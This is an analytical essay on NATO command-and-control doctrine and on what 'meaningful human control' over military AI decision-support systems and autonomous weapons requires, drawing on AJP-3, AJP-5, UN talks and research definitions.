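# Meaningful human control over military AI: human command and machine-supported control in NATO doctrine

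## How commanders and staffs make decisions, and where AI enters

Command and control (C2) is the direction of armed forces. Command is a commander's authority and personal responsibility to lead and decide. Control, called "doctrinal control" here where the word might suggest control over a machine, is the work of making sure that forces carry out those decisions, coordinating them and correcting problems. A common view in and around NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, is that command must stay human while artificial intelligence (AI) may take over much of the work of control. The hope is that this division keeps human control meaningful, so that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system for its effects to reflect their judgement and be their responsibility. Whether it does depends a good deal on how a headquarters makes decisions.

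### The commander and the staff

A NATO commander is one person to whom the alliance has given a mission. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), known as AJP-3, focuses on the commander of a joint task force, which combines land, sea, air and other units for a single operation. No one person could read everything such a force reports, let alone coordinate its fuel, flights and field hospitals, so a staff of officers does this for the commander. The staff is divided into numbered directorates: J1 handles personnel, J2 intelligence, J3 operations, J4 logistics, J5 plans and J6 communications, and some headquarters have directorates up to J10. A chief of staff sets priorities among them, and a legal adviser and a political adviser report to the commander.

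In AJP-3, the staff's job includes helping the commander to understand situations, make and implement decisions, control operations and assess progress. Only one of these tasks is called control. Software that takes over staff work may therefore also play a part in making decisions, and what helps the staff does not necessarily count as control in the doctrinal sense.

Staff work follows a "battle rhythm", a timetable of briefings and meetings. The day usually starts with the commander's brief, which covers the past 24 hours and the next 24 in detail, and the following 48 in outline. Working groups prepare analysis, which boards then present to the commander or someone acting for them, for guidance or a decision.

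### One decision, from sensor to assessment

Suppose a NATO force holds the near bank of a river, and its planners have assumed that the enemy cannot cross. A reconnaissance drone then films trucks carrying bridge sections towards the far bank. The steps described below come from AJP-3 and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, 2026).

The drone was over that road because people had made earlier choices. The head of J2 chairs a board that ranks competing requests for reconnaissance. The commander keeps a short list of what they most need to know, called the commander's critical information requirements. Staff officers can propose entries, but only the commander approves them.

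J2's analysts combine the footage with other reports and judge what the enemy may be about to do. The trucks then appear on the common operational picture, a layered map of friendly and enemy forces, civilians and important sites. Much of what the sensors collect never reaches this map. According to AJP-3, the main goal of information management is to cut information down to its "minimum essential elements", because too much information, badly managed, can leave a commander knowing less about the situation.

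Under AJP-5, a significant change in planning assumptions is a reason to start planning again, and the bridge sections are such a change. A planning group from across the staff works through seven steps:

1. Initiation: the group frames the problem and works out how much time there is.
2. Mission analysis: the commander takes part in person and gives the planners an initial intent, a short statement of the purpose of the operation and the result wanted.
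3. Development of courses of action, the alternative plans. Here they might be to shell the crossing site, to bring up the reserve, or to give up the bank and fight further back.
4. Analysis: the planners refine each course of action and, if time permits, wargame it, ideally against both the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves.
5. Validation and comparison: the group measures the options against the commander's criteria and recommends one.
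6. Decision: the commander accepts an option, changes it, merges it with another or orders a new one.
7. Plan development: the staff turns the decision into a concept of operations and then a detailed plan.

The commander formally chooses an option late in the process, at the sixth step, but has already given guidance, set the criteria and reviewed the tentative options while there was still time to add or remove some. Before that review, the staff also narrows the choice by testing each option for feasibility, acceptable cost, completeness, difference from the other options and fit with the mission. If an option fails a test and the planners cannot repair it, the commander does not see it.

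J3 then writes and distributes the orders. In an ongoing operation, these are often fragmentary orders, which change only part of the original order. Subordinate commanders need time to make their own plans, so NATO's rule of thumb in AJP-5 is that when headquarters plan one after another, each should use no more than a third of the time available.

The last step in the cycle is assessment. The staff checks whether the force did what the order required (for example, whether the shells landed on the crossing site) and, separately, whether this had the effect the commander wanted (whether the enemy has given up on crossing). A working group draws conclusions from the data, and an assessment board puts recommendations to the commander, who can order changes to the plan. NATO's AJP-3 states that assessment needs military judgement and "cannot become mechanistic".

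Headquarters often don't have time to complete these steps in order, so they work on them in parallel, and the commander decides on incomplete information. Strikes on particular targets go through a separate process called joint targeting, in which staff officers select and rank targets and match weapons or other means to them. Much of the military AI that has drawn public attention is used in this process.

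### Two models of the decision cycle

Officers commonly describe this sequence as a loop. The best-known version comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who divided it into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with feedback between the steps. Observing is watching the drone footage. Orienting is working out that trucks with bridge sections mean a crossing, and what could be done about it. Deciding is the commander's choice, and acting is the shelling. AJP-3 uses Boyd's loop slightly differently, to model how other people make decisions. NATO planners look for ways to influence an opponent or another audience at each point in its loop.

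NATO also has its own model. Van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, in *AI in Military C2-Systems*, trace it to a 2018 concept by Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops ideas for future forces. The model has three phases, collecting, decision-making and effecting, and a central element, connecting, that links them. In the river case, connecting would be the networks and procedures that carry footage to J2 and orders to the guns. Van Rijn and colleagues, three of whom are serving officers, prefer this model because it breaks Boyd's broad idea into parts and makes it easier to see where a technology fits.

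The models correspond only roughly. Observing matches collecting and acting matches effecting, but orienting is harder to place. It starts while analysts are still sorting footage and continues until the commander understands the options, so it falls on both sides of any division between handling information and deciding.

In both models, speed relative to the opponent matters. If the order to fire arrives while the trucks are still on the road, the enemy has to change its plan. If it arrives once the bridge is up and tanks are across, it is too late for the situation it was meant for. Boyd's followers call the faster side's advantage "getting inside" the opponent's decision cycle. NATO's AJP-3 states that the key to successful command and control is the ability to understand an operation's surroundings faster than the opponent does, and that a commander who waits for complete clarity ends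 in paralysis. Van Rijn and colleagues likewise prefer a satisfactory decision on time to a flawless one that comes late, although they acknowledge that time pressure can lower quality. However, AJP-3 also advises that the battle rhythm should leave commanders and staffs enough unscheduled time to think.

### What AI does at each stage

Military AI today consists overwhelmingly of narrow systems, each built for a task such as recognising objects in images or translating text. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), a guide for commanders published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, stresses that these systems get their abilities from data and not from explicit programming. They can therefore fail unpredictably in conditions that their training data did not cover, and in war an enemy will try to create such conditions.

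Van Rijn and colleagues sort AI for decision support by whether it describes, predicts or prescribes. They connect description and prediction mainly with gathering and processing data, and prediction and prescription with making sense of the data and deciding. Action itself lies beyond these functions.

Description is the most familiar use. The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and the software now also draws on satellite images and other sources. It marks possible targets, friendly forces and civilian infrastructure on a map, and human operators make the final decision to engage. In the river case, such software would pick the trucks out of hours of film. Van Rijn and colleagues report that in 2020 Maven identified and targeted an object in under a minute, compared with 12 hours by traditional methods. The comparison is loose, since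 they also write that processing reconnaissance data typically took 15 to 20 minutes in the 1990s and 2000s, but even compared with that, the time saved is large.

Prediction would mean estimating when the trucks will reach the water, or which of several crossing sites the enemy is most likely to use. J2 already does something similar when it works out the enemy's most likely course of action.

Prescriptive software goes further and recommends what to do. It might rank the crossing sites as targets, propose a weapon for each or draft a course of action. Maven already recommends how to engage targets, but in 2023 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, acknowledged that it did poorly at choosing the best order of attacks and the right weapon. That assessment is three years old, so it is weak evidence about such software today.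 Van Rijn and colleagues expect large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to suggest creative courses of action.

As for acting, Ukraine uses AI to steer drones to their targets where jamming would defeat a human pilot.

Van Rijn and colleagues conclude that systems such as Maven remain in the phases of sensing and processing data, and that nobody plans to let them make decisions. They may well be right about the plans, but their first conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own scheme, because Maven makes recommendations, which the scheme places in sensemaking and deciding.

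NATO's planning doctrine mentions AI briefly. An annex to AJP-5 on future planning lists AI and machine learning for "data informed decision-making" among the things planners should consider. AJP-3 warns more generally that commanders and planners need to understand how their tools support the work and what biases the tools may introduce, which applies to AI as much as to any other tool.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

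A decision-support system is software that analyses data, predicts or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Software that flags the trucks and ranks the crossing sites is decision support, even if the commander relies on it heavily. A munition that circles over the river bank, looks for bridging vehicles and strikes any it finds is an autonomous weapon. A drone that flies the last stretch to a truck by itself is not an autonomous weapon if its operator selected that truck as the target.

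People also describe the human role by its position relative to "the loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without a person approving its actions or supervising it. The labels fit single steps better than whole operations. The drone's operator is in the loop when choosing the truck, but out of it once jamming cuts the link and the operator can no longer recall the drone.

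The same holds inside a headquarters. Chochtoulas and Nayyar call for a human in or on the loop when forces use AI in high-stakes settings. The risks they name include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Van Rijn and colleagues want the final decision to stay with the commander, but they ask only for humans on the loop for systems that help the staff understand the situation. Under that arrangement, a person would have to approve shelling the crossing site, but not each machine judgement that made it look like the right place to shell.

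### What force NATO doctrine has

The procedures above come from doctrine, which is agreed guidance on how forces operate. NATO issues it as Allied Joint Publications (AJPs), which all build on a capstone volume, AJP-01. The member nations approve each text through the Military Committee or one of its boards, a standardization agreement records their agreement to use it, and the NATO Standardization Office publishes it. AJP-3 went through this process in August 2025 and AJP-5 in June 2026. NATO explains in AJP-5 that its planning policy is prescriptive, whereas doctrine is descriptive and supplies common terms and processes. Doctrine is also not legally binding. AJP-5 is "intended primarily as guidance" for commanders and their staffs, and the obligations of international law exist whether or not doctrine repeats them. Nations can also add to the common text. The UK Ministry of Defence's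 *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2017, last updated January 2026) is an edition of AJP-3 with British national elements. NATO's description of command as a human activity in AJP-3 is therefore good evidence of what the allies have agreed to regard as sound practice, but it does not legally ban other practices. The article by van Rijn and colleagues and the handbook by Chochtoulas and Nayyar carry even less weight, since they give their authors' views and no nation has agreed to them.

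If AI were added to the river case at every point where the staff would welcome it, software would find the trucks, select the reports worth the commander's attention, predict the crossing site, discard the options that failed its tests and rank the others. An officer would brief the result, and the commander would pick the top-ranked option and sign the order. A person would still perform every formal step of command, which leaves the question of whether command stays human in more than name when AI does the work of control.

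## What makes human control meaningful

The worry that a person may approve a machine's actions without really controlling them comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners asked for "meaningful human control". The phrase has since spread to military AI in general, including software that helps a headquarters make decisions.

### From a campaign paper to the UN talks

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013 it published a paper on its own government's policy. The government had said that British weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what that control consisted of. The group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It later argued that almost nobody accepts a machine using force without any human control, but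 that a person who presses a button because a computer tells them to, without understanding what is happening, does not really control the weapon either. Control must therefore involve more than having a human somewhere in the process, and "meaningful" stands for whatever else is needed.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory credit Article 36 with popularising the term "meaningful human control" and describe it as the most widely used term for control over military AI. However, Roff and Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, observed that people in the debate still used different terms and disagreed about where the problem lay and whether it called for a policy or a law.

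States have mainly discussed the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 its member states agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over.

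The group decides by consensus, so its wording has to suit both states that want a ban and states that build such weapons. Its later drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". US policy also uses "judgement", and "context-appropriate" lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation. Article 36, by contrast, had defended "meaningful" partly because the word is general and does not depend on context. "Meaningful human control" is still in use. Reaching Critical Will, a project that monitors disarmament talks, reports that one delegation used both phrases together in discussions before the group's March 2026 session, when it called for a ban on systems that do not allow for such control.

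A United Nations (2026) transcript records that the experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. They agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding. The treaty's member states took up the question at their review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had also proposed negotiations. The conference instead agreed to spend two years "elaborating" a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Anews'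 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol.

The convention currently has no protocol specifying how much human control a weapon needs, although the general law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all weapons. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. Boardman and McNeish think that many of the same principles apply to military AI more broadly, which seems right, but no diplomatic text obliges anyone to apply them.

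### What the concept requires

Heijnen (2024) gives the usual short definition of meaningful human control, that humans, not AI, should ultimately remain in control and carry the moral responsibility. This is circular because it uses control to explain control. The definition based on understanding, time and power over a system avoids this problem. Boardman and McNeish similarly write that people who lack the time, the understanding or the ability to influence a system in an informed way have only an illusion of control. Delegates at the UN talks call this "nominal human control".

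In the river case, an officer who approves a strike on the advice of the truck-finding software needs to understand how it can go wrong. For instance, it may confuse bridging trucks with timber lorries in footage taken from above. The officer also needs time to look at the footage and the power to refuse, which in practice depends partly on working in a headquarters where people sometimes do refuse. Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another, so an officer with an hour to spare and full authority still cannot judge a recommendation they do not understand.

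Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worked out the requirement for weapons in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They started from how armed forces already use weapons, since nobody can call back an artillery shell either, and arrived at three elements:

1. The people who operate a weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that the attack is lawful.
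3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that people can control it effectively.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in 2018, drawing on the debate about free will. Some philosophers in that debate hold that people control an action when it comes from a capacity that is their own and responds to reasons. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp lacks this kind of control because no reason would have made them stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this idea into two conditions for machines.

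They call the first condition "tracking", which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose the commander wants to stop the crossing and to spare civilians. A munition that tracks these reasons strikes the bridging truck but not the ambulance behind it, and it would not strike the truck either if the truck turned out to be carrying refugees. The second condition is "tracing", which means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who helped design or use it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour.

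Neither condition mentions a person who approves each action. Horowitz and Scharre look mainly at the operator, whereas for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven the person who matters may be an engineer or a commander who made a decision months earlier. This suits military organisations, where dozens of people shape what a system does. It also makes tracing easier to satisfy on paper, since an organisation can nearly always find someone to name. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, partly address this problem by translating the two conditions into four properties that developers can work towards. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which would rule out naming an officer who had no real say.

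### How NATO's researchers describe control

NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which coordinates defence research among the allies and their partners, set up a task group on meaningful human control called HFM-330, after its Human Factors and Medicine Panel. Boardman belonged to the group, and he and McNeish list fifteen members from seven countries, most of them from government laboratories, universities and research institutes. The group's findings appear in the organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025). The report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Unlike doctrine, this research report does not record what the allies have agreed.

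Boardman and McNeish give the group's working description of meaningful human control, which is that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, either to produce an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. This covers decision support as well as weapons. The report discusses several kinds of AI, from planning and search algorithms to deep learning and generative AI.

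It classifies control by when people exercise it, how many people exercise it, and whether it is direct or indirect. People exercise real-time control while the system is running and prior control beforehand. An operator who steers a drone away from a village has sole, direct, real-time control. In another case, a commander bans drone flights east of a certain road, a legal adviser checks the order, and a technician programs the boundary into the drones. All three share control and exercise it in advance, and the commander's part is indirect because it works through an order to other people. Much of the control in a headquarters is of this kind.

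An earlier NATO team had broken human control down into six dimensions, on which HFM-330 built:

- freedom to choose among all the available courses of action;
- ability to change the system's behaviour, in real time or by setting limits in advance;
- time to decide and to intervene;
- understanding of the situation;
- understanding of the system, including where its information comes from and how good it is;
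- ability to predict how the system will behave in its surroundings.

Each of these is a matter of degree. For example, software that discards options before the commander sees them reduces the commander's freedom of choice without removing it.

According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the report also lists 17 methods for keeping control meaningful, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations. The group uses a "holistic bow-tie model" to show how these methods combine. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, several of whom were members of HFM-330, had already set out such a model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). Their model puts human control at the centre of a map and connects the small system of one person and one machine to the larger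 systems around it: organisations, societies and the global environment. It joins these levels because a measure on one may be useless without a measure on another. For example, a screen can show how confident the software is in each target, but this helps only if the organisation has taught its officers what the figure means and lets them act on it.

Flemisch and colleagues also separate effective from meaningful control. They point out that a drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively, whereas a well-trained police dog is both effective and under meaningful control. This adds a moral standard that the definition above does not contain. Under that definition, the dealer's control is meaningful even though he uses it to commit a crime. This narrower definition seems more useful for command and control because it separates who governs a system from whether they govern it well.

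The model helps designers by showing them where to look for gaps. It does not give commanders a way to determine whether a particular system is under enough control, and the task group stressed that no universal solution exists.

### Three test cases

An officer who approves every strike recommendation without reading it is formally in the loop, but Horowitz and Scharre would not count this as control because the officer makes no informed, conscious decision. This holds whether the officer trusts the software too much (automation bias) or has to handle forty recommendations an hour.

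HFM-330's working description is less clear here. It concerns the ability to make informed choices, and an officer who has the time and training to read the recommendations but does not bother still has that ability. The six dimensions are stricter because they include actually understanding the situation. The difference between having control and exercising it usually matters little, but it decides the answer in this case. The stricter reading is better because it is hard to see how an ability that nobody uses helps the people near the target.

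Under the tracking and tracing conditions, meaningful control may belong to the commander rather than the officer. The software might respond well to the commander's reasons, and its behaviour might lead back to a commander who had it tested, knew how often it erred and chose to rely on it. The officer's approvals would then add nothing to the commander's control. If there is no such commander, the officer is what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly control, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

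A mine laid years ago is different because an engineer officer thought about where on the river bank to put it and knew exactly how it worked. It is also far easier to predict than any AI. But the mine is arguably a very simple autonomous weapon, and it shares the feature that worries critics of advanced ones. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

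In the week after the officer laid the mine, all three of Horowitz and Scharre's elements may have been in place. If, years later, the war is over and farmers are driving along the bank, the officer's information about the target and the context is worthless. The mine does not track anyone's reasons, since it responds to weight, whether a tank's or a tractor's. Tracing may well succeed if the army kept its records, because the officer understood that mines can outlast wars. Somebody would then be responsible for a weapon that nobody controls. Flemisch and colleagues describe a thrown spear as uncontrolled once people can no longer influence it strongly enough before it takes effect. That stage lasts a second or two for a spear but can last for decades for a mine.

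A ship's missile defence also depends on decisions that people made in advance. Boardman and McNeish cite point defence, the close-range protection of a ship or a base, as a case where the necessary reaction may be too fast for human supervision, so prior control may be the only kind available. In automatic mode, the system fires without anyone approving each shot. A captain could control it beforehand by using that mode only in dangerous waters, limiting it to one sector of the sky and to objects that fly low, fast and straight at the ship, and setting conditions under which it shuts itself off.

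This arrangement does well on most of the definitions. The captain made an informed decision when switching the system on, and the crew had trained with it. Speed and course are crude signs of a missile, but over open sea they closely match the captain's reasons for firing, so tracking largely succeeds. Tracing leads directly to the captain. However, Boardman and McNeish add the demanding condition that whoever sets the limits must think through the moral and legal contingencies beforehand, because nobody will have time later. If a civilian aircraft in trouble could meet the criteria for an attack, the limits were wrong from the start, and the captain was wrong to believe that the system was under control.

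A weapon that fires without a human approving each shot can therefore be under more meaningful control than software whose every recommendation a human approves. The ship differs from the mine mostly in how long the earlier judgement stays valid. The captain decides about the next few hours, in waters the crew can watch, and can switch the system off when a ferry appears. If the ship enters a busy strait with the same settings, its situation starts to resemble the mine's.

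### Is the term too vague to apply?

Boardman and McNeish report a concern that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous, and lacks the unifying theory it would need, to be a good tool for policy or law. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik cites this concern, and several states share it. Boardman and McNeish's list of rival phrases supports it, since writers combine nouns such as involvement, supervision, validation, judgement and agency with adjectives such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "substantive". Elands (2023) found no international consensus on a definition. Calvert (2025), who writes about autonomous systems in general, still saw so many diverging uses that he proposed a common framework to align them.

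One of HFM-330's draft requirements for engineers is that a system must give a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The group put "sufficient time" in brackets, and each project has to replace it with a value that testers can measure. A sceptic could fairly say that this leaves the whole problem open, because the difficulty lies in deciding how much time is enough.

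Defenders of the term reply that it should leave standards such as "sufficient time" open. Sufficient time means something different for a planner choosing between courses of action than for a crew under missile attack, and a single figure for both would be absurd. Boardman and McNeish conclude that no one approach to human involvement can suit every military use of AI. The law of war also uses open standards. It obliges armies to take "feasible" precautions and to avoid "disproportionate" harm to civilians, and military lawyers apply these words case by case.

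This is a good answer to the charge that the term is useless. The term was clear enough to expose the unread approvals and the forgotten mine without a numerical threshold. The answer is weaker if the term is to serve as a legal limit, because the armed forces that want a system would often decide what counts as sufficient control over it. Hard cases are also common. An officer who spends twenty seconds on each recommendation is neither clearly in control nor clearly a rubber stamp, and none of the definitions sets a minimum time. Someone has to set and defend that minimum for each system, ideally after testing real officers with recommendations that contain deliberate errors.

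### Two meanings of "control"

People who discuss military AI often hold that humans must keep meaningful control. Many of them also hold that AI may take over much of the control in "command and control" as long as humans keep command. These views are compatible because they use "control" in different senses. The first refers to people's power over a machine, and the second to control as military doctrine defines it.

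The two meanings of "control" can appear on the same page. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), a paper from NATO's centre of expertise on command and control (NATO C2COE), uses the doctrinal meaning in its title, as part of the abbreviation "C2", but opens with a quotation about "the level of human control in the system", which uses the other meaning. A hurried reader could take "AI may do the control" as permission to leave the AI unsupervised, or "humans must keep control" as a ban on software that schedules fuel deliveries.

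Careful wording prevents these mistakes, but the activities still overlap. Suppose a munition is circling over the river bank, and a staff officer watching the video calls it off because a civilian convoy has arrived. The officer is correcting how the force carries out the commander's order, which is doctrinal control. The officer is also the human on the loop, and so helps keep human control over the munition meaningful. If the headquarters gives this monitoring to software, doctrinal control continues and may become faster, but no human is supervising the munition. The commander would then have to compensate in some other way, for example with a smaller search area or a shorter flight time. A headquarters that hands over all of doctrinal control to software therefore cannot assume that the commander will retain meaningful human control.

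## What NATO doctrine says about command and control

The view that humans should command while AI does much of the work of control takes the terms "command" and "control" from military doctrine. It would carry much more weight if NATO's members had agreed to it in their doctrine, which they approve jointly. The fullest account of command and control is in six short paragraphs (1.36 to 1.41) of AJP-3, NATO's doctrine for the conduct of operations.

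### The six paragraphs in AJP-3

In paragraph 1.36, NATO defines command and control as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and in implementing orders. The activities are the easiest of these to automate. Software can track which units have reached a river, but it is hard to see how it could hold authority over them or answer to a court for their actions.

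In paragraph 1.37, NATO writes about understanding a situation faster than the opponent, and adds that planning at the right tempo allows both commanders and their "authorized subordinates" to make timely decisions. Decision-making therefore comes under command and control as a whole rather than command alone, and several people do it.

The most important sentence for the debate about AI is in paragraph 1.38, where NATO calls command an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that involves authority, personal responsibility and accountability. NATO adds that this ties command to a commander. The essence of command is creativity and will. Command includes both legal authority and a human authority that people earn by being credible and competent.

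The wording is strong, but it describes command rather than setting a rule. The sentence contains no "must" or "shall" and does not mention machines, so NATO may only have wanted to distinguish command from procedure. "Deliberate" is harder to satisfy than "human", because a human commander could sign every recommendation without reading it, and that would barely count as deliberate.

In paragraph 1.39, NATO writes that a commander's effectiveness depends on leadership, which it describes as the ability to provide purpose, direction, trust and motivation. Later in AJP-3, NATO lists qualities that command requires, including intellect, moral and physical courage, diplomacy and intuition. Software can arguably imitate some of these already, but physical courage requires a body that can be harmed. NATO also writes that command occurs wherever the commander is.

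In paragraph 1.40, NATO defines control as an authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of others not normally under that commander. This authority includes responsibility for implementing orders. NATO also calls control a capability that brings together the other "joint functions", such as intelligence, firepower and supply, to provide what the commander's goal requires. Control keeps an operation moving in the intended direction and changes its course in time if someone considers this necessary, but NATO does not specify who.

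If a commander orders the reserve brigade to a crossing site and a blocked road delays it, someone has to notice the delay, judge whether it matters and send the brigade another way. NATO doctrine treats all three tasks as control, including the judgement.

NATO adds that control becomes harder when civilian partners take part. A commander cannot order a relief agency off a road, so coordination, or keeping out of each other's way, may be the most the commander can achieve. Control in NATO doctrine therefore includes dealing with people who are free to refuse, which most people who propose automating control probably don't have in mind.

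NATO writes in paragraph 1.41 that a staff often executes control within the commander's guidelines. The staff has to organise planning to support the decisions ahead and make sure each decision is made at the right level. It should aim to pass on short, timely direction and guidance rather than produce large, complex orders.

According to this paragraph of NATO doctrine, commanders often leave the execution of control to a staff, which in AJP-3 consists of people. The paragraph is still the best support for the idea of machine control, because if commanders can leave execution to others, those others might include software. The word "often" allows exceptions, but the most natural ones are commanders who exercise control personally or through their subordinates.

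### Definitions that do not quite match

In paragraph 3.27 of AJP-3, NATO describes command and control more narrowly, as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces placed under them. This description omits the responsibilities, activities and implementation of orders included in paragraph 1.36. Under the narrower description, a staff officer who monitors fuel deliveries helps with command and control but does not take part in it. Under paragraph 1.36, the officer's work is arguably part of command and control, because it is one of the activities through which a commander gets orders carried out.

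The wording of paragraph 1.36 is the better candidate for the definition because it matches the entry in AJP-3's glossary, which is labelled "NATO Agreed". Paragraph 3.27 only lists command and control as one of the joint functions, and nothing there suggests that it is meant as a competing definition.

The same glossary defines command as the authority that a member of the armed forces holds to direct, coordinate and control forces. This makes command human by definition, since software cannot be a member of the armed forces in any ordinary sense. It also makes control one of the purposes of command authority, so control falls under command in doctrine, although the phrase "command and control" suggests the two are equal.

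The glossary of NATO's *AJP-5* contains the same definitions of command and control and labels both as agreed. The entry for control in *AJP-3* lacks that label, so either the allies agreed on the definition in the ten months between the two publications or the label was left out by mistake.

AJP-5 also defines an information system as equipment, methods and procedures, and "if necessary" personnel, that process information. This definition comes closer to supporting machine control because it makes people optional. NATO therefore recognises that machines can do some work alone, but it calls this work information processing and does not equate it with control. Anyone who would give control to AI because control is mostly information processing needs to argue for that claim, since it is not in the glossary.

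NATO's capstone doctrine, *AJP-01* (Edition F, December 2022), says that a commander must fuse leadership, formally allocated command authority and control to accomplish a mission. It describes control as the manner in which the commander manages and directs forces within that authority, whereas AJP-3 describes control as an authority itself. AJP-01 adds that the way a force blends these three elements is fundamental to how it orchestrates its fighting power. The words "fuse" and "blend" make it harder to argue for separating control from command and giving it to a machine.

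AJP-01, NATO's capstone doctrine, was current when NATO wrote AJP-3. NATO lists harmonisation with Edition F of AJP-01 first among its 2025 changes to AJP-3, so it evidently considers the two documents' descriptions of control compatible. They are compatible if control is an authority that commanders hold and AJP-01 describes how they use that authority.

Doctrine also uses "control" for a particular degree of authority over troops. When a nation places forces under a NATO commander, the terms of the transfer specify what the commander may do with them. Under "operational command", the commander can use the forces throughout the assigned area. Under "operational control", the commander can use them only within the plan that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, has approved, and must normally keep units intact. Operational control gives less authority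 than operational command, but the nation still grants it to a commander, not to a staff or a computer.

The line between command and control is also unclear when orders change. In paragraph 3.96, NATO writes that directing is implicit in command, and that commanders direct their forces by, among other things, approving plans and orders and adjusting tasks. Under paragraph 1.40, however, changing the course of an operation is part of control. An order that sends a reserve brigade along a different road could therefore count as command, because it adjusts a task, or as control, because it corrects the operation's course.

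### Where automation and AI come in

The six paragraphs do not mention AI, and neither do the passages of AJP-3 on decision-making, information management and the running of operations. In discussing coordination, NATO uses "autonomous action" to mean action by units of people. It warns that a unit acting on its own without a full picture of the situation may fire on friendly troops.

NATO mentions automation in paragraph 3.96, which discusses how commanders decide: "Despite automation, responsibility and accountability for actions lies with the human who executes C2." NATO assumes that automation will play some part, and it makes a human responsible for the results of command and control together, although the surrounding passage is about decision-making as an aspect of command. If AI could take over control as a separate function, one would expect the sentence to refer to command alone.

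It is less clear which human NATO means. Since a staff often executes control, the phrase could refer to the officer who ran the software. But elsewhere in AJP-3, NATO writes that commanders may delegate authority but always retain responsibility. The officer's responsibility may therefore add to the commander's but cannot replace it.

The sentence establishes who is responsible for an automated action, but it does not require that person to have had meaningful control over the system. Taken alone, it would permit a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

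Other advice in AJP-3 partly fills this gap. It says commanders should consider the staff's recommendations and then apply their own judgement. They may appoint a "red team" to attack the logic of the plan, or an outsider to question the planners' assumptions, because a close-knit planning team can slide into groupthink. NATO wrote this with human advisers in mind, but a red team could also attack a machine's recommendation, although this takes time that headquarters often lack.

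NATO readily accepts automation that only moves information. AJP-3 advises headquarters to send information automatically, if possible, to those who need it, so that people have less to pass on by hand. An annex covers "engagement space management", which means coordinating, sequencing and prioritizing what different units do in the same area. In practice, this is a large part of control as the doctrine defines it. According to the annex, networked systems make planning quicker and more accurate and control more dynamic. Planning software may also greatly reduce the need for liaison between parts of the force, as long as the network is secure and reliable.

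In the same annex, NATO advises commanders not to rely completely on technology for this work and to keep an independent backup where possible. Networks should fail in a way that gives people a chance to fall back on something else. In NATO's air traffic examples, an agency using "positive control" regulates identified aircraft by electronic means. Under "procedural control", aircraft follow orders and procedures that the force has agreed beforehand, which still work when the electronics do not. Even under positive control, the agency holds the authority and responsibility, however much of the work the equipment does. NATO urges caution here because the technology may fail, and the annex contains no moral or legal argument that people ought to do the work.

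NATO takes a similar view of calculation in AJP-5. Planners who wargame a course of action may use mathematical models and simulations, but these simplify reality and depend on the quality of their inputs. The results indicate trends and are only one factor to consider.

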